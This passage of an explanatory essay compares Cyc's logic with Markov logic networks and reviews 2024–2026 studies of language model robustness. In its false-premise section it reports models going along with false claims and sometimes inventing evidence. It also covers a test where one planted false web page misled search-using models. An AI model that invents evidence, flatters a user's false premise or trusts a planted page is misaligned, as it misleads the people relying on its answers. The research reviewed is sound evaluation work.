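A system that learns from many sources is protected more directly against errors. If a thousand pages give 1946 and one gives 1944, the wrong page has little effect, and nobody has to find and correct it. This fails when the pages share a mistake, as they probably did about Truman's height.

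## Do probabilistic systems and language models fail more gently?

If a knowledge base holds two birth dates for Trump, Cyc collects the arguments for each, then chooses one or gives no answer. A probabilistic system can also give an uncertain answer, such as that the president was probably Truman. Some of these systems use the same kind of rules as Cyc but attach a number to each. They help show whether brittleness comes from writing knowledge down as logic or from treating every rule as either true or false.

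### Rules with weights

In *Markov logic networks*, Richardson and Domingos (2006) proposed giving every statement in a logical knowledge base a weight. (Domingos later counted Cyc as a failure.) In ordinary logic, a state of the world that breaks even one rule is impossible. In a Markov logic network, a state that breaks a rule of weight *w* is only *e*ʷ times less likely than one that keeps it, other things being equal, where *e* is about 2.718.

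Suppose the rule "birds fly" has a weight of 2, and Pip is a bird. If Pip flies, the rule holds, and if he doesn't, it is broken. The first state is therefore *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second:

*P*(Pip flies) = *e*² / (*e*² + 1) ≈ 0.88

Now add the rule "penguins do not fly" with a weight of 4, and the fact that Pip is a penguin. Whatever Pip does, he breaks one of the rules. Flying breaks the rule with weight 4, and staying on the ground breaks the rule with weight 2:

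*P*(Pip flies) = *e*² / (*e*² + *e*⁴) ≈ 0.12

Here the contradiction only changes a probability, whereas in classical logic these two rules and a single penguin would be enough to prove any statement, including that Truman was nine feet tall.

The penalty also grows with each exception, so under the rule "smoking causes cancer", a world becomes gradually less likely with each additional healthy smoker. Richardson and Domingos called an earlier probabilistic scheme "still quite brittle" because it treated a world with one healthy smoker as no more likely than one where every smoker was healthy.

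Trump's two birth dates can have weights too. If the 1946 date has a weight of 3 and the 1944 date a weight of 1, and he must have been born on one of them, the network gives Truman a probability of 0.88, which is more useful than no answer. But swapping the weights lowers Truman's probability to 0.12. And if 1944 is the only date in the knowledge base, with a weight of 4, the network gives it a probability of 0.98 and returns Roosevelt's height. A wrong assertion with a high weight leads a probabilistic system to a wrong answer much as it does a logical one.

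Richardson and Domingos tested their method on the computer science department at the University of Washington. They collected 3,380 facts, mostly from the department's web pages, and asked four of its members to write rules. The resulting 96 rules included that a student has at most one advisor, and that if a student is an author of a paper, so is her advisor. Such rules are usually but not always true, and together the 96 were inconsistent.

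The program had to work out who advised whom. The rules were inconsistent, and anything follows from inconsistent rules, so the researchers couldn't use plain logic as a comparison. Instead they looked for the states of the world that broke the fewest rules, counting every rule equally. This scored 0.059 on a scale where 1 means ranking every true student-advisor pair above every false one. When the program learned a weight for each rule from data, the same rules scored 0.215. Two statistical methods that didn't use the rules scored 0.054 and 0.015.

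All these scores are low, partly because the data were too incomplete to identify most of the advisors. Weights didn't raise the score of every set of rules. When the researchers added rules that a program had produced by revising the volunteers' rules, the combined set scored 0.084 without weights and 0.011 with them.

The method also seems unlikely to have worked at Cyc's size. With 96 rules, a computer of the time took between two and 24 minutes to calculate the probabilities for a few thousand possible pairs. Cyc now has about 300,000 times as many assertions as there were rules in that calculation.

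### Why Cyc gave up numbers

Lenat and colleagues originally gave every assertion in Cyc a numerical certainty, but later removed most of these numbers. Lenat explained why in 1995 with an example. It is very likely that you can see another person's nose and not their heart, but nobody knows exactly how likely, so an ontologist who has to enter a number might make one up, such as 0.99982.

Assigning numbers to rules causes trouble when a second ontologist wants another rule to take precedence and gives it 0.99983. Lenat wrote that builders of expert systems had fallen into this trap and were storing information in the fourth and fifth decimal places. Because any two numbers can be compared, each invented figure also ranks its rule against every other rule in the system, including those its author has never seen. This becomes unmanageable when dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of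 thousands of rules. Cyc kept numbers only where somebody had real statistics, and otherwise relied on comparisons between assertions.

Markov logic partly answers this objection, because a program can learn the weights from data. But the program needs data that show how often each rule holds. A university's web pages record who wrote which paper, but hardly any database records which people can see each other's noses. The weights also affect one another. When two rules mention the same things, the weight of one no longer corresponds to the probability that it holds, so an ontologist can't choose a sensible weight by considering that rule alone.

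Giving up numbers was therefore reasonable for a team that wrote its knowledge by hand. The drawback was that Cyc could rank Truman above Roosevelt but usually couldn't show the user by how much.

### Changing one thing in a question

A language model stores what it learns in billions of numbers, not in a list of rules that could be given weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model is good at predicting text, and what it has learned about Trump's birth date is spread over many of them. The former intern thought that such models, unlike Cyc, degrade gracefully. One way to test this is to take questions that a model can answer, change one thing in each, and count how many it still gets right.

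Golsefid (2026) did this with 100 grade-school math problems in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. She altered them in seven ways, at up to five strengths, and gave the resulting 4,473 test questions to four models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. All but the first and last rows give more weight to heavily altered problems.

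| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 94 | 89 | 72 |
| Different wording | 97 | 92 | 87 | 69 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 99 | 94 | 85 | 47 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97 | 95 | 68 | 73 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87 | 74 | 69 | 56 |
| Impossible premise (share noticed) | 7–8 | 7–8 | 7–8 | 47 |

The rows for wording and misspellings support the former intern. An inference engine written to read `birthDate` fails when given `dateOfBirth`. The two stronger language models did almost as well when Golsefid reworded a problem or added many typing errors. These were already older models when she published, and the weakest of the four, phi4-mini, is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

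The last row is very different. Golsefid changed these problems so that they had no answer, and the right response was to point that out. In such a problem, someone might give away 15 of her 12 pencils. Three of the models flagged the impossibility in fewer than one case in ten. In the rest, they typically did the arithmetic and returned a number, as the chemistry programs did when they calculated an alkaline pH for an acid.

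Golsefid had told the models to give a final number, which may have discouraged them from objecting. But under the same instruction, they still objected when a problem left out a necessary quantity, which they noticed 92 to 95 percent of the time. They seem to be much better at detecting missing information than errors.

### False premises about facts

A math problem sets its own premises, so a model might reasonably accept an odd one. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) instead used about 13,000 real-world claims from health, science and Wikipedia. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand. For Trump's birth year, the mildest version would be "Was Trump born in 1944?" and the strongest would demand an article, with sources, about his birth in 1944.

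They tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two sizes of Qwen 3, with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models now write before they answer. With reasoning, the models failed to reject 26 to 42 percent of the false claims, averaged over the five phrasings. With the strongest phrasing, they failed to reject 37 to 70 percent. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

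Some of these failures would have happened without a false premise, because a model that doesn't know a fact will also get the neutral question wrong. The effect of the phrasing is more informative because the claims stay the same, but it may partly reflect obedience. Someone who demands an article supporting a claim is asking for one-sided writing, which a human ghostwriter might also supply.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57 percent of them, the model had expressed doubt somewhere in its reasoning. In 82 percent of those, it made small mistakes while gathering evidence, then built on them until it reached a coherent, confident and wrong conclusion. This resembles the former intern's description of Cyc.

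People who missed the error in a Moses question at least felt less sure of their answers. The models expressed doubt in their reasoning, but their final responses sounded more confident than when the same models answered without reasoning. About 12 percent of the failures also included invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

More capable models do somewhat better, but the problem remains. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested a range of models on 350 open-ended questions about quantum computing and 350 questions that contained a false premise. One of the latter assumes that Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, solves a much broader class of hard problems. GPT-5.2 Pro got 81 percent of the open-ended questions right but only 65 percent of those with a false premise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80 and 66 percent. The two sets contain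 different questions, so the false premises may not account for the whole gap.

Students in the Moses experiments answered about half of the faulty questions as if they were sound. The models' results fall in a similar range, but nobody gave the two groups the same questions, so these figures can't show which is more easily misled.

### One false page among true ones

Training on many pages protects a model against a mistake on one of them. But many models now also search the web before they answer, and then rely on a handful of pages. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested what happens when one of those pages is false, using small artificial internets where a single plausible but false article appeared at the top of the search results and the true sources were still available.

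Accuracy collapsed in all six leading models tested. The models hardly searched further, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. A person might also trust the first result, but these models could have read the other pages and noticed the disagreement.

This is the only test in which Cyc's design looks better suited to the problem, because its argumentation is meant to consider both sides. Cyc might still have chosen wrongly, since its preferences could also favor a well-made fake.

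Additional true pages do help if the model reads them. *MIRAGE* (2025) found that a planted false document misled models less often as the number of correct documents in the collection grew. Having several independent routes to an answer protects a knowledge base in the same way.

### A clause that doesn't matter

The best-known experiment on small changes is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They turned 100 grade-school math problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. In a separate test, they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a mention that three of the apples somebody bought were green. This cut some models' accuracy by up to 65 percent. Many people took the results as evidence that language models don't really reason.

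The first finding has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the original models. Once they allowed for 50 versions of one problem not being independent, they found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of those eight. The researchers didn't test problems with irrelevant clauses, so their criticism doesn't apply to the more dramatic result.

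Golsefid started from the same 100 problems. Her table shows that irrelevant sentences hardly affected o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered the score of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, by about 20 points. This suggests newer models have largely overcome this weakness, at least when the extra sentences are plainly irrelevant.

A clause that seems to call for a calculation is harder to ignore. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared such clauses with neutral filler that contained the same numbers. The misleading clauses lowered the models' accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the filler lowered it by 5 to 7. Filler without numbers made no measurable difference, so the added length alone doesn't explain the errors. The models used information that looked useful, which is usually sensible in a math problem.

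Small models remain vulnerable to irrelevant information. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used math problems in Bengali, adding it lowered one 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54 to 13 percent. Small models trained to reason did much better, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much text.

### A wrong step in the reasoning

The closest parallel to a wrong assertion in an inference chain is a wrong step in a language model's reasoning. Researchers can create one by stopping a model partway through a solution, inserting a mistake, and letting the model continue as if the mistake were its own. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), a second model inserted mistakes such as changing 1.5 to 15 or replacing one arithmetic operation with another. As the title indicates, models can repair such errors without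 anyone pointing them out.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) measured how much accuracy falls when a model's first reasoning step is wrong. The drop was typically 3.7 to 11.4 percent in open-weight reasoning models, though the largest version of Qwen3 was unaffected. The researchers couldn't run the test properly on most commercial models because their makers don't let users insert text into the model's reasoning.

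This is the best evidence for the former intern's claim. The language models kept most of their correct answers, but a knowledge base with only one proof per question would lose nearly all of its correct answers if someone corrupted one premise in every proof. The few that survived would do so by luck, as with the birth year 1945, which still leads to Truman.

How the models kept their right answers matters, though. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes after a researcher corrupts one of a model's written steps. The model may carry the error through to a wrong answer, notice the error and correct it, or reach the right answer without correcting it. In the third case, the written steps did not determine the answer.

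If a language model writes that Trump was born in 1944 and then correctly names Truman as the president when Trump was born, something other than the written reasoning produced the name, so the user can't trust the explanation. In Cyc, the proof that the user reads is the one that produced the answer. A wrong date is therefore more likely to make Cyc's answer wrong, but someone who knows the right date can find the error in the proof.

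### What Lenat and Marcus wanted models to learn

In 2023, Lenat and Marcus made the charge of brittleness against language models. They said the models sometimes make mistakes that no person would make. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether Romeo dies during the play, it said there was no way to know. It also gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe.

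They thought the second mistake had a deeper cause. People don't bother to write down that cats can breathe, because they assume everyone knows it. A model that learns from text would therefore miss much of the common sense that Cyc's ontologists had spent four decades writing down. Lenat and Marcus listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, including deduction, explanation and knowing the limits of its own knowledge, and wrote that language models struggled with most of them.

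They proposed that Cyc could check a model's statements and reject false ones. It could also generate millions or billions of common-sense statements as training material, or remove false statements from the text a model learns from. It could draw further conclusions from a conversation and give them to the model, and find reasons for the model's answers, with a source for each premise.

The argument about unwritten knowledge looks weak now, because language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, without Cyc. Chaudhri and colleagues, who want a successor to Cyc, acknowledge that models do very well on tasks that need knowledge of the world, even though most of that knowledge is implicit. People may never write that the dead can't be sad, but they write millions of stories in which only living people are sad, and a program that learns to predict those stories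 has to pick up the pattern. Models have also become much better at deduction and now find long mathematical proofs.

The complaint about trust has held up better. Models still accept false premises and sometimes invent evidence, and their explanations don't always show how they reached an answer. Lenat and Marcus were right that something outside the model should check its output. But this doesn't mean the checker should be a huge store of common-sense assertions, which are themselves only usually true.

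In one of their examples of such a partnership, a project for the National Library of Medicine, Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic had data on patients' genes and diseases. Statistical methods found many links between mutations and diseases, but most were noise. For each link, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it. One chain of about ten steps led from a mutation through a nearby gene, a protein and a chemical reaction to weak bones.

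A search through a large knowledge base could also find a plausible chain for a false link. But the chains usually implied further predictions that researchers could check against the patient records, for example that the patient should also have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D. These checks gave them evidence that didn't depend on all of the chain's premises being right.

### A model that translates and a solver that reasons

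Another way to combine the two is to have the language model translate a question into formal logic and leave the reasoning to a solver, a program that draws inferences from formal statements. The model tolerates loose wording, and the solver makes no mistakes in deduction. This would remove Cyc's difficulty with `dateOfBirth` and `birthDate`, as long as the model chose the predicate that the solver's rules use.

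Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question into CycL. The question was whether you had touched something blue in the French capital on a certain day in September 2022. The result looked good enough to amaze the Cyc team at first. Its last line was:

`(touched ?object ?date)`

The translation has no term for "you", and the line connects the object with the date instead. The Cyc team read this line as meaning that the date had touched the object. GPT-3 also used several predicates that were wrong or had the wrong number of inputs.

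A person who saw this line would guess what it was supposed to mean, but a solver uses it exactly as written. If the predicate doesn't exist, the solver finds no answer. If it exists but means something else, the solver may give a valid proof of an answer to a different question. The weakness of hand-built logic therefore reappears when English is translated into logic. Similarly, in math, if a model writes a program that wrongly subtracts the three green apples, the computer will do the subtraction correctly and return a wrong answer.

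Długosz and colleagues tested a simple hybrid of this kind by having the eight affected models write a short Python program for each problem, so that the computer did the arithmetic. With the simpler of two program formats, only one model still did significantly worse on the varied problems, and its result was barely significant. But rewording the worked examples in plain English helped almost as much, with two models still doing significantly worse. These results give little reason to think the exact calculation caused the improvement.

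Lenat and Marcus suggested using Cyc to repair bad translations from English into CycL. Cyc could use the garbled CycL and the English sentence to work out what was meant, then check whether it could already prove or disprove the result. This check would catch a translation that contradicts something in Cyc, but not a wrong one that is consistent with everything in Cyc.

Their second, cleverer suggestion relies on Cyc's ability to turn its own assertions into passable English. A model could translate that English back into CycL, and any difference from the original assertion would show exactly where the model had gone wrong. Repeating this with millions of assertions would give the model extensive training. But because it would learn from Cyc's somewhat stilted English, it might still mistranslate what people write.

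### A new shared resource

Chaudhri and colleagues want to build an open collection of knowledge modules rather than another enormous system like Cyc. Their plan came out of a 2025 workshop with more than 50 participants. A programmer could install the modules as easily as a code library, and people could inspect each piece of knowledge and see where it came from and in which contexts it applies.

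A module in the proposal doesn't have to use logic and could contain rules, probabilities, causal models or even unambiguous English. According to the proposal, this kind of knowledge is most useful where rules already exist and accuracy matters, as in calculating income tax, and it could also help detect false claims, which language models can't do reliably on their own.

Open modules would address one of Cyc's problems, since outsiders could search them for contradictions and test them on real tasks. Modules might also limit the damage from a wrong assertion, much as microtheories do. But people who write modules separately are even more likely to use the same word in different ways. Chaudhri and colleagues give the example of "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol". A rule that you can pour out whatever something contains works for the bottle but not for the wine. If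 the rules of two modules that share the predicate `contains` are combined, the conclusion may be false even if every assertion is true as its author meant it.

The group hopes to keep modules consistent "whenever possible" and wants to spend less time debating the ideal way to represent knowledge. That seems realistic after Cyc's experience, but users would still need some way to reason with contradictions. The researchers suggest that language models might help write the knowledge, and note that there is little research on this. A model that makes mistakes like GPT-3's would add errors faster than ontologists writing by hand.

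### Where one bad step should be fatal

Chaudhri and colleagues' list of languages includes Lean, in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. The checker tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the whole proof if even one doesn't. Mathematicians use Lean because it is brittle in this way.

The need for exactness grows with the length of a proof. If a language model wrote a proof with 10 million lines of Lean, a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need almost a year to finish it.

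Trusting the model because it is very reliable wouldn't be enough either. If it made a mistake in only one line in a million, the proof would contain about ten mistakes, with about a one in 22,000 chance of having none. A checker that accepted a proof with ten small mistakes would be worthless, because any one of them could lead to a false conclusion.

A language model paired with Lean is a hybrid like the one Lenat and Marcus wanted, in which the model can make mistakes and a logical system catches them. Translation is a weak point here too, since Lean can't check whether the formal statement of the theorem matches what the mathematician meant to prove. But that statement and its definitions are usually short compared with a long proof, so mathematicians can examine them closely.

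Lean can also list the axioms that a proof depends on. Mathematicians agree on a few standard ones, and these don't have exceptions, so a conclusion that follows from them is as certain as they are, even after millions of steps. Cyc's premises, such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile", do have exceptions. A checker could approve every inference from them to the conclusion that a parent watching a daughter's first steps is smiling, and the conclusion could still be false because the parent is crying.
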